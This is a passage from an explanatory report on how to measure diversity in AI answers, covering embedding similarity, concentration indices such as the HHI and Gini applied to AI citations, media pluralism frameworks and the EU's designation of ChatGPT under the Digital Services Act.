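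These counts vary so much between methods that none of them can be the true number of ideas, and coarse settings did sometimes give exactly two on the original answers. Labels for what each answer compared time to are better evidence, and they require no embeddings. River appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers, compared with 80.5% of the new ones. Weaving appeared in 3.3% of the original answers, less often than a thief (4.5%).

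One metaphor was dominant, and many others appeared rarely. That contradicts the description of two clusters, but it hardly makes the models look diverse, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't argue that it does. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned nearly all the labels. A separate run labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The main comparison it identified in each answer was among the original labels for all 100 new answers and 96 of the older ones. Both the labeller and the checker were language models, so they could make the same mistakes, though it is easy to verify whether an answer mentions a river.

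Time was also a convenient example. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, food and the internet, and answers about time were the least diverse within each model.

The rare metaphors already appear under an ordinary prompt, so simpler changes than retraining, such as rewording the prompt, might bring out more of them. If models could produce only two metaphors, developers would have to retrain the models. Jiang and colleagues argued for changes in training after min-p, an alternative sampling method, failed to remove most of the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is little evidence about the others, and that no one had shown that min-p increases diversity.

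### How similar are two different ideas?

The more important objection concerns the 0.8 threshold. A slogan for a phone case and an essay about oxygen will have dissimilar embeddings whoever writes them, but two people's metaphors about time share a topic, a language and probably a length, so the texts will be fairly similar even if the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. They identified pairs of such answers in two ways, by having a language model label each answer's main idea and by clustering the embeddings.

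| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (*Artificial Hivemind*, with min-p) | not given | 81% | 61% |

A fifth to a third of pairs with different ideas are therefore above the threshold, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers say the same thing. But the original pairs exceed it two to three times as often, so a real effect remains. This ratio is rough because the 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, while the comparison pairs come from a pool of many models. Part of the difference may be each model's own style.

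When the Leinster–Cobbold formula uses raw embedding similarities, their scale makes almost any set of answers to one prompt look uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the original measurement in their newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers. This corresponds to a Rao's entropy of 0.191 and an effective number of 1.24, so 50 answers count as little more than one. But even 50 answers that all express different ideas, with a similarity of 0.70 between every two, would have an effective number of only 1.42.

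The earlier finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models also lacks a human baseline, but Schaeffer and colleagues add a second reference point. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 randomly drawn answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to no overlap between the models than to complete mixing, but far from both.

The closest thing to a reply from Jiang and colleagues is a more cautious version of their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as saying that the metaphors "form just two primary clusters", while the more cautious version describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". It calls the similarity of unrelated answers a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline", and presents training as one part of the solution alongside sampling methods. It also acknowledges that embeddings may not capture the full range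 of creative variation. It does not cite the re-analysis, so the changes may have had other causes.

### Comparing models with people

Neither team compared the models with people who had answered the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models are less diverse than the writers they might replace. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of human writers might favour the metaphor just as heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they discarded them.

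*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) does include a matched human comparison, though for different tasks. People and models gave new uses for everyday objects, listed words as unrelated to each other as possible, or wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, the researchers used one sample of human responses as a reference. They then measured how much of the reference sample was reached by a second human sample and by an equally large model sample. A reference response counted as reached if at least one response in the other sample had an embedding close enough to its own.

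The second human sample covered about 89% of the reference responses on each task. At temperature 1, the models covered 50% to 55% on average, and the best result for any model on any task was 67%. The gap was largest for unusual responses, those far from the centre of the human distribution. Its size also depends on what counts as close. The models' coverage was 21% to 36% of the human sample's with a strict definition and 60% to 70% with a loose one. The human sample covered more under every definition tested.

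This is better evidence for homogeneity than a similarity threshold, because any bias in the embeddings towards shared topics affects the human comparison too. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the human sample came from many people and each model sample came from one model, the same mismatch as comparing a single model with a whole newsroom. However, even when Yang and colleagues pooled the answers of several models, the larger pool covered less than the human sample did. They tested only five fairly small, older open models, so their numbers don't apply to today's leading systems or to the requests in *Artificial Hivemind*.

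## What do market concentration measures show, and what do they miss?

Economists who study markets usually measure concentration, the opposite of diversity, by how much of a market its largest firms hold. To apply their measures to AI citations, researchers need only the number of citations each outlet receives. They don't have to decide how similar two outlets are, which is probably one reason studies of AI citations use these measures so often. The most common are the top-k share, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) and the Gini coefficient, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders by concentration.

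### Three measures of the same citations

The top-k share is the percentage of all citations that go to the k most-cited outlets. It is easy to understand, but the choice of k can change which assistant ranks as more concentrated. Assistant A divides its citations equally among five outlets, while assistant B gives 62% to one outlet and 70% to its top five combined. B is therefore more concentrated at k = 1 (62% versus 20%), but A is more concentrated at k = 5 (100% versus 70%).

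The HHI is the sum of the outlets' squared percentage shares. A's HHI is 5 × 20², or 2,000, and B's is 62² + 19 × 2², or 3,920. The maximum is 10,000, when one outlet has every citation. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the Simpson index, which is the reciprocal of the order-2 Hill number, so the HHI, like that number, gives rare outlets little weight. B's 19 minor outlets have 38% of its citations but contribute only 76 of the 3,920 points.

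*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) measures the traffic that ChatGPT and Google send to websites. It uses a normalised HHI, which is zero whenever all shares are equal. The formula is (HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where HHI is on the 0–1 scale and n is the number of outlets. B scores 0.36 and A scores 0. A would still score 0 if it spread its citations evenly over 500 outlets.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't reflect the number of outlets. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of citations against the cumulative share of outlets, ordered from least to most cited. If every outlet has the same number of citations, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the two as a fraction of the area under the diagonal.

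B's 19 minor outlets are 95% of its outlets and hold 38% of its citations, so its curve rises slowly to that point and then climbs steeply to 100%. The area under the curve is 0.215 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, which gives a Gini of (0.5 − 0.215)/0.5, or 0.57. The Gini can also be calculated without a graph, as the average difference in citations between two outlets picked at random (5.7 for B) divided by twice the average number of citations per outlet (2 × 5 = 10 for B).

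Now add an assistant C, which cites only two outlets, 50 times each.

| | Outlets | Top-1 share | Top-5 share | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 | 20% | 100% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 20 | 62% | 70% | 3,920 | 0.57 |
| Assistant C | 2 | 50% | 100% | 5,000 | 0 |

Assistant C is the most concentrated of the three assistants by HHI, but its Gini is the same as A's. The Gini measures how unequally citations are spread among the outlets an assistant cites and leaves out those it never cites, so it can't show on its own whether AI answers rely on too few sources.

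### How a long tail changes the Gini

Suppose A keeps its five main outlets, with 20 citations each, and also starts to cite new outlets once each.

| New outlets | Total outlets | Top-5 share | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 83% | 1,403 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 405 | 20% | 96 | 0.19 |

A's citations become more diverse at each step, and the top-5 share and the HHI both fall. The Gini rises at first because the new outlets have far fewer citations than the original five. It peaks at about 22 new outlets and then falls, because a growing share of the outlets have the same number of citations, one each.

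For the same reason, the Gini tends to be too low in small samples, where most domains appear only once. A typical sample of ten citations from B might contain six to its main outlet and one each to four others. The Gini of that sample is 0.40, compared with 0.57 for B's full list. The HHI tends to be too high in small samples. For ten citations it can't be below 1,000, even if the system draws evenly on thousands of outlets.

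### News citations in real conversations

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found a disagreement of this kind in real data. The data came from AI Search Arena, a platform where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. The dataset covers about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025, with 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The models' answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains. Yang compared the domains with a list of news sites and identified 1,795 news outlets, which received 9% of the citations.

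| Models | News citations | News outlets | Top-20 share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,643 | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 5,396 | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 19,826 | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations, measured by both the top 20 outlets' share and the Gini coefficient. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press received 12.2%, while no outlet received more than 4.3% from Google's or Perplexity's models. But the two measures rank Google and Perplexity in opposite orders. Google's models gave a slightly larger share of their citations to their top 20 outlets, while Perplexity's had a higher Gini coefficient.

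Yang attributes this to Perplexity's long tail of outlets with only one or two citations. That is plausible, but sample size probably matters too. Perplexity's models produced almost four times as many news citations as Google's, an average of 14 per outlet compared with 6. A larger sample includes more rarely cited outlets and also increases the difference in citation counts between them and the most cited ones. Drawing 5,396 of Perplexity's citations at random and recalculating the Gini would show how much of the gap with Google remains. The top-20 share is a better measure of whether a few outlets dominate, and it is similar for Google and Perplexity.

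None of these measures accounts for which outlets are at the top. OpenAI's models, whose citations were the most concentrated, also had the largest share of news citations to high-quality outlets by the ratings Yang used, at 96.2%, compared with 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. Other outlets republish reports from news agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press, so some of the concentration may come from citing the original instead of a reprint.

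Two later studies calculated the Gini coefficient for all cited domains, not only news. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined how often AI search systems cite AI-written pages. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked citations in four industries, including telecommunications and sporting goods, from January to March 2026.

| Study | ChatGPT or OpenAI models | Gemini or Google models | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
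| Yang | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Perplexity has the lowest Gini of the three systems in both later studies but not in Yang's. Both the systems and the questions had changed by then, so these figures can't show whether Perplexity became less concentrated. The questions alone affect the Gini, since the average in *Don't Measure Once* ranged from 0.68 for sporting goods to 0.75 for telecommunications.

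*Synthetic Sources?* also complicates Yang's explanation. Perplexity gave 31.6% of its citations to its top 25 domains, more than ChatGPT (29.9%) or Gemini (27.9%), but its Gini was lower than theirs. It also had the longest tail, with 88% of its domains cited no more than twice, compared with 83% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini. If a long tail always raised the Gini, Perplexity's should have been high. Its Gini may have been lower because a longer tail lowers the Gini once almost every domain is in the tail, as the example of A's new outlets suggests.

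### What the antitrust thresholds are for

The HHI's official thresholds are meant for reviewing mergers, so they may not suit citations. In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. If a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points, and either the market is highly concentrated or the merged firm has more than 30% of it, the authorities presume that the merger will harm competition, though the companies can try to rebut this. When firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, so a merger between firms with 20% and 5% adds 200 points.

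These thresholds have changed since the 1982 guidelines, which also used 1,800. In 2010 the authorities raised the threshold for presuming harm to 2,500, with a rise of more than 200 points from the merger, and in 2023 they lowered it back to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Federal Trade Commission reports that its chairman has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. A market of five equal firms, which has the same HHI as assistant A (2,000), therefore counts as highly concentrated now but would have fallen below the threshold in 2015.

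The European Union uses different figures. Under its 2004 guidelines, the European Commission is unlikely to object to a merger between competitors in any of these cases:

- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- It is between 1,000 and 2,000, and the merger raises it by less than 250.
- It is above 2,000, and the merger raises it by less than 150.

The Commission adopted new guidelines in December 2026 for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). The April draft kept the first two cases. In the third, it replaced the HHI of 2,000 with a condition that the merging firms' combined market share be below 50%, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*.

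Officials use all these figures to identify mergers that might let firms raise prices or make it easier for the remaining competitors to coordinate. The shares measure sales in a defined market, meaning a group of products that buyers treat as substitutes. Citations have no price, and receiving many of them doesn't give an outlet the power to charge readers more. There is also no agreed market for citations. A pool of citations may include both a medical journal and a football site, but no reader would treat one as a substitute for the other.

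Without a defined market, the HHI depends heavily on how many answers and topics the researcher pools. An answer that cites five outlets once each scores 2,000, and one that cites three outlets once each scores 3,333. Three is the median for GPT with web search in *Answer Bubbles*. By the US threshold, every answer with five outlets or fewer is highly concentrated. Large pools of answers almost never reach that threshold, even when one outlet has a large share. The shares that Yang lists for OpenAI's models give an HHI of about 800, although Reuters had more than a fifth of their news citations.

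*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) estimated how many visits five AI platforms sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. The HHI of these visits ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, compared with 57 for ordinary search. Even Perplexity's HHI, about eight times that of search, was far below any antitrust threshold, whereas most short answers would exceed the US threshold. The US media regulator once built a diversity index on the HHI, but for local media markets. Nobody has established how high the HHI of citations must be before readers are worse informed.

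The HHI is more useful for comparisons over a fixed list of outlets. Zhou and colleagues found that the monthly HHI of Perplexity's referrals rose from about 260 in the early data to about 590 at the end of 2025. The index can't explain the rise. One possible cause is that many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, which may have left Perplexity with fewer outlets to choose from. To test this, the researchers calculated the HHI of the sites Perplexity could still reach, weighting each site by its search traffic in 2022. It stayed below about 100, so blocking accounts for little of the concentration. Most of it must come from the sites Perplexity selects or from what its users ask and click on.

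### Domains and owners

All three measures also depend on what counts as one source. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) counted the same 131,514 links by domain, which groups all of wikipedia.org together, and by host, which separates en.wikipedia.org from de.wikipedia.org. The choice made little difference here. The most-cited 18.4% of domains received 80% of the links, as did the most-cited 21.0% of hosts.

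Grouping outlets by owner can raise the HHI substantially. The antitrust formula for a merger applies here. If one company owns two of A's five outlets, each with a 20% share, counting them as one source adds 2 × 20 × 20, or 800 points, and raises A's HHI from 2,000 to 2,800. If the company owns all five, A's HHI becomes 10,000.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) used both groupings in 77 countries. It compared the HHI of news citations from seven AI systems with the HHI of audience traffic to news sites, and found that the AI systems amplified existing concentration. The traffic HHI serves as a baseline for the citation figures, which an antitrust threshold can't provide. Citations were most concentrated where a few owners already dominated the news, but the ratio of citation HHI to traffic HHI was highest where ownership was more dispersed. The second result may be partly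 arithmetic, since a small baseline makes a high ratio more likely.

Sometimes the owner of a source also owns the AI system. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese company Baidu, gave 70.8% of its citations to its 20 most-cited domains, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. Wenxin's most-cited domain, with 20.0% of citations, was Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform. ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited ByteDance's news platform Toutiao most often (13.6%). The top-k share and the HHI would have been the same if these domains had belonged to independent companies. To look for favouritism, the study compares each domain's share on its owner's assistant with its share on other companies' assistants. Even then, a domain may be the wrong unit, because many authors and publishers post on Baijiahao and a count of domains treats them as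 one source.

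## How do media regulators score pluralism, and does it carry over to AI answers?

Media regulators worry that one owner may gain too much influence over public opinion, or that citizens may hear too few points of view, whereas competition authorities examine mergers to see whether firms could raise prices. Media regulators have spent decades developing scores for these risks. Their methods assume that news comes from outlets with known owners, audiences and editorial lines, but someone who asks an AI assistant about a government decision may see none of these.

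### The distinctions media policy uses

A country has external pluralism if its outlets differ from one another, even when each is one-sided, as many British newspapers are. An outlet has internal pluralism if it carries a range of views, as British broadcasters are expected to do by law. If most people in a country relied on one assistant, that assistant would need internal pluralism. Competing assistants with different leanings could provide external pluralism instead, but the models in *Artificial Hivemind* gave rather similar answers, and few people are likely to put every question to several assistants.

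Philip Napoli's *Deconstructing the Diversity Principle* (1999) separates source, content and exposure diversity. Source diversity concerns who owns the outlets and who works in them. Content diversity concerns the formats, people and ideas they present, and exposure diversity concerns what audiences actually read, watch and hear. Increasing one kind can reduce another. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, points out in *Measuring the diversity of news content online* (2025) that a larger supply of news can narrow what one person sees, because it gives a social network more material for tailoring a feed to that person's taste.

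The sources cited in an AI answer are a poor guide to what users are exposed to. *Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in only 1% of visits. Users therefore see the text of the answer but don't read most of the pages it cites, at least on that occasion.

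### The Media Pluralism Monitor

The Media Pluralism Monitor scores the risks to media pluralism in the 27 EU countries and four candidate countries. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, at the European University Institute in Italy, runs it with EU co-funding. It measures the conditions in which the media work rather than how varied the news is. National experts answer questions about these conditions, which gives about 200 variables per country. According to the centre's *Media Pluralism Monitor* page, these feed into 20 indicators in four areas.

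Before the centre revised the Monitor in 2025, it counted an answer that indicated low risk as 0, medium risk as 0.5 and high risk as 1. An indicator with two low answers, one medium and one high would score 37.5%. The centre then averaged the indicators in each area. It also changed any indicator score of 0% to 3% and any score of 100% to 97%, to avoid suggesting that a risk was absent or certain.

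The overall scores in the 2026 edition are consistent with a plain average of the four areas, as the centre's pages *France 2026* (2026) and *The Czech Republic 2026* (2026) show:

| Area | An example of what it covers | France | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Protection | The safety of journalists | 40% | 36% |
| Market Plurality | The concentration of ownership | 71% | 74% |
| Political Independence | Political control of outlets | 39% | 35% |
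| Social Inclusiveness | Minorities' access to the media | 34% | 61% |
| Overall risk | | 46% | 51% |

Higher percentages mean more risk. France's overall score looks moderate because good results in other areas offset a far worse market score. Weighting the four areas equally is a value judgement, much like choosing q in a Hill number.

The 2025 edition replaced three bands of risk with six, according to the centre's *MPM 2025 results* (2025). Small differences can still change a country's label, as with the Czech Republic (51%, "medium-high" risk) and Portugal (49%, "medium-low"). The latest edition, published on 29 June 2026, puts Serbia in the high-risk zone, according to the Serbian media association ANEM's *MPM 2026* (2026). The EU average was 49%, and Sweden had the lowest risk at 26%, according to the news agency Lusa (2026).

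Little of this transfers directly to AI answers. The Monitor assesses whether a country's institutions make pluralism likely, and an expert can find out whether a law protects journalists or who owns a television channel. But nobody outside an AI company can answer most of the equivalent questions about how it trains a model to treat sources.

### Ofcom's share of references

Ofcom's 2015 measurement framework groups evidence under availability, consumption and impact. Availability is the number of news providers people could use. Consumption covers how many people use each provider, how often, and whether they use several. Impact, meaning influence on people's opinions, is the hardest to observe, so Ofcom uses proxies such as how important or trustworthy people say a source is. Ofcom also considers context, including the range of views within each outlet and how outlets are run. It has advised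 against fixed limits on anyone's share of the news market.

Ofcom uses the "share of references" to compare television, print, radio and websites on one scale. A survey asks people which news sources they use and how often. Each source a person names is weighted by how often they use it, and a provider's share is its percentage of the weighted total. If one person watches the BBC daily and reads the *Guardian* once a week, and another reads only the *Guardian*, every day, the BBC has 7 of the 15 weekly references (47%) and the *Guardian* has 8 (53%).

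Ofcom calculates the shares for both retail brands and wholesale suppliers. ITN, for example, makes the news programmes of ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5, so the three brands share one supplier. The same distinction would be useful for AI. At the retail level, someone who gets news from ChatGPT every day adds seven references a week to ChatGPT's total. At the wholesale level, an analyst could divide those references among the outlets ChatGPT cites. If ChatGPT had 10% of all references in a country, and 22.8% of its news citations went to Reuters, as Yang found for OpenAI's models, Reuters would gain about 2.3 percentage points.

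That calculation requires both a citation count and a survey of use. Some studies, such as one by the British think tank IPPR, only count citations. The calculation also assumes that an outlet's share of citations reflects its share of influence on the answer, which is doubtful when systems read pages they don't cite.

### More outlets but fewer topics

Ofcom's 2025 paper tests whether people who use more news outlets also get more varied news. Ofcom's economists bought a month of browsing data on about 8,500 UK internet users from autumn 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They extracted almost 58,000 headlines from 23 news outlets, turned each into an embedding, and reduced the embeddings from 384 dimensions to five. An algorithm then grouped similar headlines into 106 topics, the largest of which was the reality show *Married at First Sight*.

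They then calculated the Shannon entropy of each person's topics and outlets, leaving out anyone who had read fewer than ten articles because entropy is unreliable in small samples. The economists scored people individually because a pool can look diverse even when each reader sees only one subject. They rescaled the results so that 0 was the lowest value in the sample and 1 the highest. A regression gives these predictions:

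| Where a person starts all their online news reading | Outlet diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets' own homepages | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Social media | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Search engines | 0.80 | 0.19 |

People who relied on search engines used far more outlets but read about fewer topics. The difference in topic diversity persisted when the economists skipped the grouping and averaged the distances between headlines instead. A newspaper's homepage shows one outlet's stories on many subjects. Someone who types a query has already chosen the subject, which Ofcom suggests may explain the low topic diversity for search. The data show only associations, so the explanation may instead be that people with narrow interests prefer to search.

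Users of AI assistants also choose their own subjects, so a low topic score would reveal little about the assistant. Nor does a topic score measure the range of viewpoints. Ten articles on Brexit from ten political camps would all count as one topic, while a mix of celebrity news, crime and football would score well. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a rising number of outlets as evidence of more diverse content.

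### The FCC's Diversity Index

In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to express pluralism as a single number. It wanted to relax its rules against owning both a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same area, so it needed to know in which local markets it could allow such mergers. Its Diversity Index applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared shares, to local news.

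The FCC first gave each medium a weight, based on a survey of where people got local news. Television received 33.8%, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, weekly newspapers 8.6% and the internet 12.5%. It then divided each weight equally among that medium's outlets, added the shares of outlets with the same owner, and squared each owner's total.

In a town with five television stations and one daily newspaper, each station has a share of 6.76% (33.8/5) and the newspaper has 20.2%. If the newspaper's owner buys a station, the index rises by about 273 points (2 × 20.2 × 6.76), whichever station it is. If the FCC had divided television's weight by audience, the increase would have been about 819 points for a station with 60% of the viewers and about 14 for one with 1%.

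In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court sent the new ownership limits back to the FCC. The court did not object to the HHI as a starting point, but it rejected how the FCC had applied it. In New York, the equal shares gave a community college's television station more weight than the company that owned the *New York Times*, even counting the company's radio station. The court wrote that accepting this would require it to "abandon both logic and reality". The FCC had used people's media habits to weigh television against newspapers, but ignored them when comparing one station with another.

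The judges also objected to the weight the FCC gave the internet. Most people who found local news online were visiting the websites of newspapers and television stations, which are not independent sources. The FCC's ownership limits also didn't follow from its index, since the FCC allowed some combinations that raised the index more than others it prohibited.

Both counting mistakes are easy to repeat with AI citations. A plain count of cited domains gives a student newspaper cited once the same weight as Reuters. Weighting domains by how often they are cited helps, but doesn't account for how many people saw each answer. Counting every reprint of an agency report as another source repeats the FCC's mistake about the internet.

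### RADio and models of democracy

Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues took a different approach in *RADio* (2022), a set of metrics for news recommenders, the systems that choose articles for individual readers. Instead of asking how diverse a selection is, they ask how far it departs from a reference distribution. There are five metrics:

- **Calibration** compares the topics or difficulty of the recommended articles with what the reader has read before.
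- **Fragmentation** compares one reader's recommendations with other readers'.
- **Activation** compares the emotional intensity of the selection with that of the articles available.
- **Representation** does the same for political viewpoints.
- **Alternative Voices** does the same for the presence of people from minority groups.

Each metric is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions match and grows the more they differ. Articles near the top of the list get more weight because readers are more likely to see them.

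Whether high divergence is good or bad depends on what the news should do for democracy. On a liberal view, people should be free to follow their own interests, so recommendations should match each reader's history, and readers may have little in common. On a deliberative view, people need a shared debate, so fragmentation should be low and competing positions should get equal space. On a participatory view, the news should represent viewpoints in proportion to their presence in society. On a critical view, it should favour people who are usually neglected in public debate.

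Suppose 60% of people want a higher minimum wage, 30% want to keep it as it is and 10% want to abolish it. One assistant gives each position space in proportion to its support, and another gives each a third of the space. The table shows how far each assistant is from three targets, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. In the critical target, each position's share is inversely proportional to its support, which is only one way to favour neglected views.

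| Model of democracy | Target shares | Proportional assistant | Even assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Deliberative | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Critical | 11%, 22%, 67% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A Hill number of order 1 would score the even assistant higher, with 3 effective viewpoints against 2.45. Hill numbers above order 0 are highest when the shares are equal, so a researcher who rates viewpoints with one is in effect adopting the deliberative target, usually without defending it.

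RADio's system seems the easiest of these to adapt to AI answers, because it doesn't need data on ownership or audience shares. Researchers can test fragmentation by asking an assistant the same question from many accounts. Representation is harder to test, because a newspaper's recommender chooses from a known pool of articles, while an assistant that searches the web does not. The pages the assistant retrieved could serve as the pool, but only if the logs are complete. Even then, a narrow search would make a narrow answer look representative.

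### When there is no outlet to observe

Dragomir argues that the older measures remain necessary but cover a shrinking share of how people learn about public affairs. Ownership is harder to interpret when one company runs the assistant, another supplies the computing and publishers license their articles to both. Audience figures miss people who read an answer and never visit the source. Alignment takes the place of an editorial line. It consists of the training and policies that influence what a model will say, refuse or treat as authoritative. Dragomir calls this "infrastructural editorial power". Companies don't disclose most of it, so outsiders have to infer it from repeated tests.

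Dragomir's framework sorts the evidence by how easily regulators can get it. They can already observe which assistants people use, which sources the answers cite, which publishers block AI crawlers and which have announced licensing deals. They can partly trace ownership and dependence on cloud companies. They mostly cannot see full training data, internal alignment processes or confidential contracts, and he advises them not to wait for that access.

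The main practical proposal is a regular audit in which auditors would ask the main AI assistants a standard set of questions about subjects such as elections, courts and local government, in all of a country's major languages. They would record whether each answer cites sources, what kinds it cites, and whether those sources include local and public service media. An assistant that correctly reports what parliament passed yesterday but cites only a government press release would do well on accuracy but badly on pluralism.

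Dragomir consulted 16 regulatory experts and drew up plans for seven countries, but did not collect the data. Some of the proposed warning signs lack a baseline. One is that an assistant cites its licensed partners "disproportionately", but if those partners produce 40% of a country's original reporting, 40% of the citations may be proportionate. Audience share used to provide such a baseline, and a regulator would have to choose a replacement. The audit's checklist covers types of source but not viewpoints, so an answer could pass while presenting only one side of a dispute.

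The Media and Journalism Research Center, which published Dragomir's study, is now running similar tests. Its AI Pluralism Monitor, since renamed the AI Information Map, covers ten AI systems and ten countries in its first phase. According to the centre's *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems*, researchers first list each country's relevant media, including local, investigative and minority-language outlets. They then ask every system comparable questions in English and the main local language, archive the answers, and code which sources appear and how accurately. The centre plans separate scores for outlets' visibility, source quality, and over-reliance on dominant, state-aligned or foreign sources. It has published findings for Romania, Hungary and Spain.

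With the list of outlets, the Gini coefficient can also include outlets that an assistant never cites. Assistant A cites five outlets equally often and Assistant C cites two equally often, so both had a Gini of 0 when only cited outlets were counted. On a list of 100 outlets that includes all those the assistants cite, A's Gini is 0.95 and C's is 0.98, so C now counts as more concentrated than A. Assistant B, which cites 20 outlets unevenly, has the lowest Gini, at 0.91.

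But the people who compile the list decide which omissions count, and those who code it decide which outlets are "state-aligned". Dragomir warns that a government could use such categories to favour its own "trusted sources", and recommends independent bodies with public methods. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of news sources that are domestic. This involves fewer of these judgements because it requires only each outlet's country.

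In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani defines pluralism for the AI Pluralism Index as the ability of affected people to influence how AI systems are built and used. The index scores producers on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability, mainly from public documents. For example, a producer earns credit for an advisory body with published minutes, but not for a statement of principles. Unlike the similarly named AI Pluralism Monitor, the index doesn't examine AI answers.

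Its treatment of missing evidence is worth copying. If a company has evidence for four of ten indicators and averages 0.5 on those, its overall score is 0.2 if the unknown indicators count as zero and 0.8 if they count as one. Mushkani recommends publishing the whole range. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the indicators with evidence, which were only about 40% of the total, and Anthropic scored 0.20 on about 28%. These scores can't show whose models give more varied answers, because a company could consult the public extensively and still release a one-sided assistant.

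### What EU law requires of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be classified in this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

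The main duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a company to assess these risks at least once a year, and also before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on them. In the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company, the risks include negative effects on freedom of expression and information, "including the freedom and pluralism of the media". The Commission's announcement mentions fundamental rights and elections but not media pluralism.

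Article 34 requires OpenAI to consider media pluralism but sets no minimum number of sources and no formula for measuring them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects the visibility of publishers. That is a reasonable reading, but the Commission has not yet said how it will apply the duty. It is also unclear how far the duty extends to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. The designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million EU users, but Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system", which the assessment must include.

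Another EU law, the *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), deals with pluralism more directly but has a narrower scope. According to Dragomir, it requires member states to have rules for assessing how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence, taking the online environment into account. These rules would not apply to an assistant that cites only a few outlets, because citing outlets is not a merger.

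The Digital Services Act may do more for measurement through its rules on data access. Approved researchers can request internal data from designated services to study systemic risks, and others can request data that is publicly accessible on the interface. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has used the rules to ask Google how its AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites, an effect the group regards as a possible risk to media pluralism. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI which pages ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite, and how often users open the pages it cited.

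## How many answers must be collected before a score means anything?

Researchers can't collect every answer an AI system might give, so every diversity score comes from a sample, which is most likely to miss rare outlets and claims. No fixed number of answers is enough for every system, because a few dozen may cover everything a narrow system produces, while thousands may miss much of what a broader one produces. The score also depends on which questions the researchers ask and how they access the system, and collecting more answers doesn't correct for either.

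### Why equal samples are unfair

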